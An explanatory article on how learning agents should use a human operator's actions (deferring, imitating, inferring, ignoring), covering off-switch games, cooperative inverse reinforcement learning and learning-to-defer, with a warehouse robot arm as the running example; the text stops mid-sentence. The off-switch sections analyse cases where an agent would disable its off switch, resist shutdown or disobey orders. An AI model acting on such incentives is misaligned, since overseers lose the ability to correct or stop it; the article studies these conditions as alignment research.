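# When a learning AI agent should defer to, copy or learn from the human working beside it

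## The setting, and what an agent can do with a human's action

A learning agent is an AI system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour with experience. Many such agents work beside a person who can act on the same task, such as a coding agent beside a programmer, a diagnostic system beside a doctor, or a robot beside an operator at the controls. Whenever the person acts, the agent can let the action stand, copy it, treat it as a clue to something its own sensors miss, or disregard it. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, statistics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have each studied part of this choice, often under different names.

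### A robot arm that learns on the job

One example is a warehouse arm that lifts parcels out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor belt. A camera hangs above the bin. An operator stands nearby with a joystick and can stop the arm or take over at any time. A takeover is an intervention, and the movement the operator makes during it is a correction.

Arms much like this one already work in warehouses. Robotics 247's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes software from Plus One Robotics that calls a remote worker whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The worker clicks on the next parcel in the robot's camera image, which usually takes about six seconds. A paper on the company's approach, *Human Centered Pick And Place Automation*, proposes using the same clicks to keep adapting the system's models during operation. Brightpick's *Our Multimodal AI Picking Stack*,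 a vendor's account of its own product, describes a log used for later training, which records what the robot saw on each pick, what it did, how the pick ended and how anyone fixed a problem.

The research version closest to the example comes from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*. In their system, Sirius, a robot does most of the work, a person monitors it and takes over when it struggles, and the data from each round of work help train the robot for later rounds. They write the behaviour of the pair as one formula:

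team's action rule = I × human's action rule + (1 − I) × robot's action rule

Here I equals 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. When the operator intervenes, their action always overrides the robot's. But the formula determines only the current movement, and it is harder to decide how the robot should use the correction afterwards.

Such an action rule, which fixes the action to take in each situation, is called a policy. The arm's policy turns a camera image into a movement. An agent can learn a policy through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and adjusting its policy to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that measures how well things turned out, say 1 for a parcel that lands undamaged on the belt and 0 for anything else. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* explains that the method needs no examples of the best behaviour.

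Behaviour cloning needs no reward. It takes recorded pairs of a situation and a human action, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A clumsy grip in the recordings therefore counts as much as a good one. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the examples. They give corrections a high weight and the robot's own movements just before an intervention a low one, reasoning that people grab the controls when the robot is about to fail. The weights replace a quality score, which the joystick does not provide. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction between corrective feedback, which shows how to improve, and evaluative feedback, which shows how well the agent did.

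### Four responses to one correction

Suppose the bin holds a carton with a wet, sagging base. The camera captures only the dry top, and the arm's policy selects a suction grip from above. The operator, who can see the side of the carton, uses the joystick to clamp it by its sides instead.

If the arm defers, it leaves the decision to the operator, and the carton is moved with the clamp, as the operator wants. The arm's own grip policy doesn't change, so the same image tomorrow will lead to the same suction grip and probably the same intervention. At most, the arm learns to hand over the decision on images like this one, which is the subject of the theory called learning to defer.

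Imitation looks identical on the day but has a different effect later, because training pairs the image with the clamping movement and shifts the policy towards clamping. Since the image shows an ordinary dry top, the arm will now clamp dry cartons too, perhaps more slowly and with no benefit. This is a known fault of copying an expert. A simpler one is that some human movements do not transfer at all. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a team working with Siemens trained robots to pack bags of accessories using vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and a written instruction into motor commands. People shake such a bag to settle its contents, but the models could not easily reproduce the shaking, partly because they have no memory of how many shakes have gone before. The team switched to lifting the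 bag so that gravity would settle the contents.

An agent that uses the correction as information treats it as evidence that something is wrong with this carton. It helps if the agent knows the operator's intended action, meaning what the operator would do if left alone, before anyone moves anything. In the log, for example, clamping might have dropped a third of the cartons when operators reached for the flanks, while a slow lift on a support plate dropped almost none. The arm can then choose the support plate, which neither it nor the operator had in mind at the start. For future cartons, it learns how outcomes depend on the image and the operator's intention together. Statisticians call the hidden wet base an unobserved confounder because it affects both the operator's choice and the outcome.

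An agent can also use a correction to learn about what the person wants. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes robots that treat a person's physical push as evidence about the reward they should pursue, rather than copying the push directly into their policy.

Finally, the arm can set the correction aside. The operator's sleeve may have caught the joystick, or side clamps may have a poor record. Where the operator's override always takes effect, as in Sirius, the arm can only do this by leaving the correction out of training. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves out many corrections. It updates a two-armed robot while the robot works and labels each stretch of movement by who produced it, though the paper stresses that the label doesn't measure quality. The system discards every episode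 that the operator does not confirm as a success, and any 50-step stretch that mixes human and robot movement. This keeps out bad corrections that end in failure, but not those in episodes that end well. It also discards the failures, which might have shown the robot what to avoid.

The responses can also combine. An arm may defer during the shift and imitate overnight, or defer during the shift and train on nothing.

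### What the choice turns on

What the agent should do with the human's action depends largely on which of them is less likely to err in the case at hand. An arm that succeeds on 95% of all picks may still fail on half of the shiny bags. To compare itself with an operator, the agent needs a calibrated estimate of its own chance of success, so that about 80% of the picks to which it assigns an 80% chance succeed. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found robot models miscalibrated and tested two lightweight remedies. A likely reason, according to *CalVLA* (2026), is that training a model to imitate actions does not explicitly teach it whether those actions will succeed. *VLAConf* (2026) accordingly separates how well successful demonstrations cover a situation from the probability of success, and fits that probability to actual outcomes.

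The operator's error rate also needs to be examined. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, and their corrections scored worse than both human demonstrations of the task and a trained reference policy. An intervention is therefore decent evidence that the robot is stuck, but much weaker evidence that the correction is the best response.

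An agent can benefit from the input of a less accurate human, because the human may have information the agent lacks. In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) simulated a physician who knew patients' mood and social circumstances and an agent that did not. The physician did worse than random treatment, but the agent that took the physician's intended treatment as an input outperformed the physician, random treatment and an agent without that input. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone.

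In that simulation, both parties pursued the same reward. In a warehouse, though, the operator may care about speed and the owner about breakages, or the reward in the software may be a poor description of what anyone wants. Theorists have used a model called the off-switch game to show that an agent unsure of the human's goal can have its own reason to accept an override.

Settings also differ in whether anyone ever observes the outcome. A dropped carton is obvious within a second. A customer may find a cracked jar inside an intact carton a week later, and the report may never reach the robot's log. Without an outcome signal, the agent can defer to the operator or imitate them, but it cannot find out whether they were right.

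Asking for help also takes a person's time, and mistakes can do damage. If each call takes six seconds, an arm that makes 600 picks an hour and asks for help with about 5% of them uses three minutes of a person's time every hour. One person could serve at most twenty such arms, and fewer in practice because calls overlap. Asking is easier to justify when the arm might drop glass than when it might drop socks.

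### Where the question comes from

Engineers met an early form of the problem in supervisory control, where a machine runs by itself for short stretches while a person watches and steps in when necessary. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators, and related the operator's role to the degree of automation. Scales of automation levels range from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. At the levels in between, the computer suggests actions, acts on approval or acts unless vetoed. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a related human problem, a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment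 on a range of levels, from a time when researchers hoped intermediate levels would keep operators involved and alert. A level of automation specifies who does what, but not what the machine might learn when the person steps in.

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned the choice between acting and holding back into a calculation. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. There are four outcomes to value when the program either acts or stays quiet: each can happen with the user wanting help or not wanting it. The expected utility of acting is

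p × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when unwanted)

and staying quiet has a matching formula. Take some invented values. Acting is worth 1 when wanted and 0 when not; staying quiet is worth 0.5 when the user wanted help and 1 otherwise. Acting then comes to p and staying quiet to 1 − 0.5p, and the two are equal at p = 2/3. Now add a question to the user, worth 0.9 if help is wanted and 0.8 if not. Below p = 1/3 the program should stay quiet, from there to about 0.89 it should ask, and above that it should act. The thresholds move with circumstances: a user deep in other work makes unwanted action costlier and raises the bar, and a user in a hurry lowers it.

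LookOut also learned from what people did. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, and it kept labelling new ones as relevant when the user opened the calendar soon after reading them. However, the rule accounts only for uncertainty about what the user wants. It does not cover a user who wants the right thing but chooses the wrong way to get it, which is the usual situation at the warehouse bin.

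Learning from demonstration developed separately. Zhang and Bareinboim's overview of earlier work places Atkeson and Schaal's 1997 paper in a line of research that derives policies from watching a person do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward a person seems to pursue from their behaviour. By 2009 Knox and Stone had people critique agents as they acted. Much of this research treated the human as a teacher whom the agent could do without after training. Zhang and Bareinboim dispute that for any case where the person's decisions reflect something the agent cannot observe.

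### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish which response is best if, for example, the operator sees the carton's wet base and wants the same result as the agent, but not whether a particular operator meets those conditions. Records of expert decisions involve real stakes and often cover many cases, but they include only the outcome of the action someone took. If the operator clamped the carton, nobody knows whether suction would have held, and the record may omit that the base was wet.

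Robot experiments can rerun the same situation under different methods. Gu and colleagues gave each method twenty unaided attempts per task from the same set of starting positions, so one success changes a completion rate by five percentage points. Many experiments also replace the human operator with a simulated one. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms with real participants and then with two kinds of simulated operator. Simulated operators who reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the real participants, while those who reacted to single bad actions matched it less well. The test was small, with six algorithms and eight people, and the team had tuned the better simulation on human data.

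Trials with human decision makers can assign a machine's advice at random, which isolates its effect on their decisions. In many of these trials, the system does not change, so what an agent would do with the person's actions has to be inferred. Observations of deployed agents show how often people intervene under ordinary working pressure, but these observations usually lack a comparison group. If interventions become rarer over a month, the robot may have improved, or the operator may have stopped watching closely. Gu and colleagues also found that operators intervened less as deployment went on. They use the intervention ratio to measure the operator's burden and test the robot's skill separately, without an operator.

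## Theory: deferring when the agent is unsure what the human wants

An operator who stops a robot arm may have information about the parcel that the arm lacks. But even when both have the same information, the arm's objective may differ from the operator's, for instance on whether a faster belt is worth a few scuffed boxes. The agent is then uncertain about the human's preferences.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this situation as a game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the human observes the parameters that determine it, such as how much a breakage matters compared with saving a minute. Researchers now often call such games assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind them: the robot's only objective is to satisfy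 human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts without regard to the machine watching them, whereas in the cooperative game the person can also teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a way to solve larger versions of the game. In the solutions, the human chose actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot achieved a higher payoff for the human by interpreting them that way.

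### Act, stop or ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. The agent is considering one action, such as swinging a parcel across to the belt at full speed. The action is worth U to the human, and U is negative if the human would rather the agent did nothing. The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the agent off, which yields 0.

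Write p(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The value of deferring, compared with the best the agent could do by itself, is

E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the agent's beliefs. The left-hand term is what the agent expects to achieve by asking, and the right-hand term is the better of acting and stopping.

A faultless human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. By asking, the agent therefore keeps the gains from good actions, which it would lose by stopping, and avoids the losses from bad ones, which it would incur by acting. So the expected value of asking is never lower than that of the better of those two options, and it is higher whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. Even an agent that is 99% sure of itself loses nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken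 this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Suppose the value to the human of the agent's action, U, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and stopping has a value of 0. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever U is −10. Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than acting, the better of the other two options.

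All of this depends on the human's answer being connected to U. If a loose wire tripped the off switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the agent would do better to disable the switch. An agent that treats the operator's interruptions as random has the same reason to bypass the operator.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

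0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.1 the value of deferring is 5, still far better than acting. At e = 0.4 it falls to 2, the same as acting, and above that the agent should act without asking. The agent's own best guess, to act, is also wrong with probability 0.4. Because the stakes are the same in both directions, the agent only has to compare its own error rate with the human's, and this comparison is the basis of learning to defer.

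Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it ought to do and the passenger is a poor judge of driving, so nobody would want it to offer the child a big red off switch. They model less extreme fallibility with a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. If the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of deferring becomes

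σ² × (average slope of p) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action as the action gets better. If the person presses buttons at random, the slope is zero, and consulting them brings only the loss from being overruled. The agent's uncertainty multiplies the slope, so a very unsure agent can gain from consulting even a fairly unreliable person.

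*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) analyses the game without assuming the bell curve or the formula for mistakes. It treats an erring human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite of what is good for them. Ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players, can then be applied to any pattern of belief and error. The agent's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each of those cases. Deferring is better than acting when the harm the human would prevent outweighs the benefit the human would block, each weighted by its probability.

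Whether the agent should defer depends on which kind of mistake the operator tends to make, as well as on the operator's overall accuracy. If the bad outcome in the example is −30 instead of −10, acting is worth −6 and the agent's best choice on its own is to stop. A cautious operator blocks 40% of good actions and lets no bad ones through. A lenient operator allows every good action and 60% of the bad ones. Both are wrong in 24% of cases, but deferring to the cautious operator is worth 3.6, while deferring to the lenient one is worth −1.2, so with the lenient operator the agent should switch itself off instead of asking.

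Making an agent more unsure than the evidence justifies makes it more willing to wait for the human but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the agent receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value because an agent with hardly any idea what the customer wants will often propose the wrong action. The loss grew steeper as the number of actions the agent could propose increased.

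### Obeying an order, or the preferences behind it

The off-switch game ends after one answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human gives an order in every round and the agent can learn from all the orders so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as speed or risk of breakage. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives an order that does not fit them. A blindly obedient agent carries out every order. The alternative is to estimate the weights from all past and current orders and choose the action that scores best under that estimate.

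Suppose an operator has ordered a robot arm forty times to lift a glass jar slowly, and then once orders it to swing an identical jar at full speed. An arm that always obeys will swing the jar, but an arm that estimates how much the operator dislikes breakage will probably lift it slowly, because the forty-one orders fit a strong dislike and one mistake much better than they fit indifference.

Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model, acting on the average of all possible weights given the orders so far, never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. Obeying is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two agents behave identically only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise the learning agent does better in expectation, which it can achieve only by sometimes disobeying.

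In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the agent's obedience (the probability that it follows an order) declined as it learned, until it followed the human only when the order was the best available. The agent took longer to learn from less rational humans because their orders were noisier evidence, but it eventually gained more over an agent that always obeyed because there were more mistakes to avoid. Someone who saw only the falling obedience could not tell whether the agent had learned what the human wanted or had settled on a wrong idea of it.

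### When the agent's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the true preferences are among those the agent considers. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by removing some of the features from the agent's model. For example, an arm might be able to represent speed and breakage but not noise, while working beside an office where noise matters a great deal. If the operator orders it to lift a bag of socks slowly, no weighting of speed and breakage explains the order, so the arm treats the order as a mistake and overrides it. In the simulations, agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed every order.

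Unnecessary features had the opposite effect, making agents obey more than agents with the correct model did. This may be because an agent that also considers, say, the colour of the parcel has more ways to make sense of an odd order. These agents still reached the full advantage in the end. Including too many features therefore makes an agent miss some early chances to disobey usefully, while including too few can leave it permanently and confidently wrong.

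This asymmetry is the main reason Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now, though they want agents eventually to judge for themselves which orders to follow. Human preferences are so complicated that any model of them will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and an agent will refuse an order it cannot justify under its model, even the first time it hears it.

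They suggest several precautions besides adding features, including using the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the observed orders most probable, instead of the theoretically optimal average. If the cap on the size of the weights is high enough, an agent using this estimate follows the first order it receives whenever any weights in its model would make that order the best choice. Its choices also stay the same if the designer misjudges how error-prone the human is, whereas the optimal agent's choices can change.

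Another precaution is a trial period. In one test, the agent obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether its model would have led it to take each ordered action if that order were the only one it had ever received. With a complete model, the two should nearly always match. If they often didn't, the agent concluded that its model was missing something and kept obeying. This agent did better than one without the check when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

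The simulated humans made random mistakes, and made fewer when more was at stake. Real people also have consistent biases. If an operator were always needlessly slow with large boxes, this agent would infer that the operator values handling them slowly. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not err in the way their formula describes. The ten-order check can't detect such a bias, because the biased orders still fit the model.

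Deference can also fail in other ways. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases where an error in the reward function, such as a programmer might make, removes the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises the more basic objection that an agent may not value learning, or may value it but doubt that asking would reveal our actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that the human's answer is the only source of information about U in their game, and that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn about U by itself, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore includes the agent's available sources of information among the conditions for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

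### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They show that it may then be best for the agent not to ask every time, even if the human is perfectly rational and wants the same result.

In the paper's main example, an agent has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

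| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 faces an average payoff of +2 and agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Running legacy code is a small risk whichever version the user has, and by not asking, the agent avoids a question that the user would answer badly.

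The agent would do even better by telling the user which kind of code it had. The user could then approve only the two matching combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best agent defer less often.

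Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines private knowledge on both sides with uncertainty about preferences, and his main example happens to be a warehouse. A mobile robot arm proposes a fast, long-reach grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator cannot see from the floor. The operator knows how much she cares about a toppled stack compared with a faster pick, which the arm doesn't know. For this operator the grasp is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of damage at 30%, so she expects

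0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

and would let the grasp go ahead. She would do so even if the arm asked, as long as she took the question for a routine one that revealed nothing about the shelf. Asking costs 100 in this example, and since it would change nothing the arm doesn't ask. The stack comes down although the arm knew about the danger and the operator would have wanted to prevent it.

Now suppose the arm and the operator both understand that the arm asks only when it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator knows that the bracket is damaged, and she stops the grasp. The arm assigns a 50% chance to her being someone who would want it stopped, so the new arrangement gains an average of 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 over safe and damaged shelves. Asking is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how rare damaged brackets are, because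 the arm asks only when it has found one.

Without such an understanding, the operator may learn over repeated rounds. She can learn from accidents, because a grasp from the damaged shelf causes a visible spill or collapse 90% of the time and a grasp from a sound shelf never does. Alternatively, the arm can ask whenever it detects the hazard. She will let the first grasp proceed, but she will then know to stop later ones. Asking in this way is better than never asking if the arm's estimate of the probability that she would object is above a slightly higher threshold, about 13% if each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Tong does not work out the best combination of the two approaches. He also does not work out what happens when one round changes the physical state of the next, since a toppled stack in his model is back on its shelf for the following round.

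### Repeated rounds and the human's attention

The off-switch result can fail simply because deployed agents carry on working after a refusal. In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), an agent plays 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply if there were only one round, but with 99 left it does better to skip a turn, stay on and propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding "wait" to the human's possible answers, so that the human can reject the proposal without ending the game. If the human still chooses to shut the agent down, the agent has no reason to resist. An operator with only a stop button can't make this distinction, since one press can mean either "not like that" or "stop work".

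They also point out that people find it harder to evaluate a long plan than a single step. An agent that knows this has more reason to discount the answer it gets about a plan. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable, but the agent has to ask many more questions. Their example is a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up each mug.

The basic off-switch game ignores the time and effort the human spends answering a question. If each question reduces the payoff by c, deferring in the earlier example is worth 6 − 10e − c. With a 10% error rate, deferring beats acting only when c is below 3. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, include such penalties in a game of many rounds, where the agent chooses whether to act or ask and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that, under certain conditions on both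 players' payoffs, including a penalty to the agent for asking, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. They present these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet.

In one simulation, an agent followed a fixed route that ran through patches of lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava, and the agent finished its task with no violations. It gained from deferring to someone who was far worse at the task but could recognise one kind of danger. In a more realistic test with software tools, language models played both the agent and the human. Neither test included uncertainty about preferences.

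Hadfield-Menell, Wängberg, Milli and their colleagues model a human who stays equally reliable however many questions the agent asks. An operator who answers questions all day may start approving actions without checking them. If that raised the error rate in the example from 10% to 40%, deferring would no longer be better than acting, even if asking took no time or effort.

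## Theory: handing a decision to whoever is less likely to err

Now suppose the operator and the agent both want the carton to reach the belt undamaged, and the only question is which of them should choose the grip. The agent can no longer learn anything about its goal from the operator's choices, so it has reason to defer only if the operator is more likely to choose the right grip.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea back to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. By 1957 Chow had studied classifiers that could decline to answer a doubtful case. In 2018 Madras and colleagues introduced the original form of learning to defer, which also modelled the mistakes of the person who receives the case.

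### The rule

Let a be the probability that the agent's best answer is right in the present case, h the probability that the human's answer is right, and c the cost of asking. The unit of cost is one mistake, so c = 0.05 means that twenty calls cost as much as one wrong decision. If the agent decides, the expected loss is 1 − a. If it defers, the expected loss is (1 − h) + c. Deferring is therefore better when

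h − c > a

With a = 0.80 and c = 0.05, the agent should defer only if the human is right more than 85% of the time on cases like this one. If the human is right 86% of the time, deferring loses 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19 on average, against 0.20 if the agent decides, so the agent should defer. At 84%, deferring loses 0.21, so the agent should decide.

Higher stakes can reverse that second answer. If a broken jar counts as ten ordinary mistakes, the operator's advantage of four percentage points is worth 0.4, eight times the penalty for the call. The exact threshold also depends on how the designer includes that penalty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) rescales the human's total penalty so that a wrong answer plus the call never counts as more than one mistake. The condition for deferring then becomes h > a(1 + c), and the operator, at 0.84, is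 exactly at break-even.

### One case at a time

Both probabilities belong to the case in front of the agent. Overall success rates can give the wrong answer, as in this invented warehouse:

| | Share of parcels | Agent right | Operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 80% | 98% | 84% |
| Bags | 20% | 58% | 89% |
| All parcels | 100% | 90% | 85% |

An agent that compared the totals would never ask, and 90% of the picks would succeed. If the agent instead keeps the boxes and hands over the bags, the success rate rises to 96.2%. Subtracting 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 per parcel for the calls leaves a net gain equivalent to about five more successful picks in every hundred.

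The agent's own confidence isn't enough to decide when it should ask for help, although many systems ask whenever confidence drops below a fixed threshold. If a parcel's label is so crumpled that the agent and the human operator each have a 60% chance of reading it correctly, asking for help gains nothing. On another parcel, the agent may be 90% sure and the operator 99% reliable, which makes asking worthwhile.

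The rule also works when the human has information the agent lacks, even if the agent doesn't know what that information is. For the image of a dry carton top, h is the operator's success rate over all the cartons that produce such an image, including those with a wet base. Mou and colleagues note that an expert with extra knowledge can outperform even the best possible classifier limited to the image. But the rule uses this advantage crudely, because it keeps one answer and discards the other. Combining the two answers is a different method, which belongs to the theory of using the human's choice as information.

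### Training the two parts together

The agent has to learn a and h from records that contain, for each past case, what the agent could see, the right answer and the human's answer. The natural quantity to minimize is the pair's total number of mistakes, counting the classifier's on the cases it keeps and the human's on the rest. The classifier's accuracy on cases that go to the human does not affect this total. A small classifier can therefore do better by concentrating on the cases the human finds hard, which is the argument for training it together with the deferral rule.

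A count of mistakes changes in jumps, though, and training a neural network requires a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag supplied one in 2020. Their network produces a score for each possible answer and one more score for deferring, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Training then minimises

loss = −log(share of the right answer) − R × log(share of deferring)

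where R is 1 if the human was right on that case and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the share of the right answer on every case. The second raises the share of deferring, but only where the human was right.

With one human and unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the best answer gets a share of a/(1 + h) and deferring gets h/(1 + h). Choosing the larger share therefore amounts to comparing a with h. For a = 0.80 and h = 0.86, the shares are 0.43 and 0.46, so the agent defers. A smaller weight on the second term of the loss accounts for the burden of asking.

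Training can mistakenly teach the agent to hand every case to the human. A new classifier guesses badly, so at first the pair makes the fewest mistakes if the human takes every case. If training minimized only the pair's mistakes, the classifier would then receive no correction on any case and would never improve. Mozannar and Sontag's loss avoids this because its first term trains the classifier on deferred cases too.

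Poor records can produce the same result with any loss. Suppose a warehouse has no separate outcome signal and its engineers record the operator's choice as the right answer. The operator is then right in 100% of training cases by construction, and with c = 0.05 the agent will defer whenever it is less than 95% sure of its own choice.

The other common failure is underfitting, where the classifier ends up worse than the same data would allow. It stems from the formula for the shares, even with one human. If an answer is certain and the human is always right, the ideal share for that answer is only one half. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem grows with several experts, because each share is divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. Suppose the classifier's best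 answer has a 0.80 chance of being right and each of eight colleagues has a 0.75 chance. The best answer gets a share of 0.80/7 = 0.114 and each colleague gets 0.75/7 = 0.107, so a difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.007. The right choice still has the largest share, but the agent needs far more data to find it.

The loss also gives the most weight to easy cases, which need it least. If six of the eight experts are right, it pulls on the network seven times as hard as ordinary training would, and cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy. One published remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this lowers the scores of all the other correct experts. An expert who happens to start with a slightly higher score keeps being rewarded, and the agent may never learn to call the one person who knows about, say, lithium batteries. Montreuil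 and colleagues propose estimating the classifier's confidence and each expert's reliability with separate outputs, so that raising one does not lower the others. In their comparison, only this method remained stable as the number of experts grew.

The human's accuracy also depends on what the agent shows them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose a person and a source of extra information together, before it knows what the source contains. Extra information is worth requesting when it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than requesting it adds. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, calling the operator adds 0.05, and requesting a side view adds 0.02. If the operator errs on 20% of some group of cartons with the overhead image and on 8% with the side view too, deferring has an expected loss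 of 0.25 without the side view and 0.15 with it. An agent that errs on 18% of these cartons should defer while the side camera works and decide for itself when the camera is broken.

They also found that a natural way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for the choice of person by a loss for the choice of information, can send cases to the wrong person. In their example, one expert carries a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another carries a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first expert, without extra information, is the better choice. With one common type of training loss, however, the trained system effectively compares the geometric means of each expert's two penalties, 0.30 and 0.20, and chooses the second. The first expert's mean is higher only because it includes the 0.90 option, which the agent would never have used.

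All these methods need the human's answers on many past cases, which a new employee can't provide. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a way to predict a person's mistakes from a small sample, as few as twenty labelled images, and use the predictions to fill in the missing answers. Systems trained this way performed nearly as well as ones trained on complete answers. But all ten experts in the test were synthetic. On the datasets with ten categories, each expert was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two, so twenty images, two per category, reveal much of the pattern. A real person's mistakes are unlikely to be so regular, so a real newcomer would probably need to provide a larger sample.

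### When the human tires, changes or goes home

A person's accuracy also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

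The correction to the rule is simple on paper. The fixed h becomes h(t), the human's chance of being right on this case at this time. To estimate it, Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule a memory of the sequence so far, including whether the human's most recent observed answer was right. They compared this with an ordinary system that ignores time:
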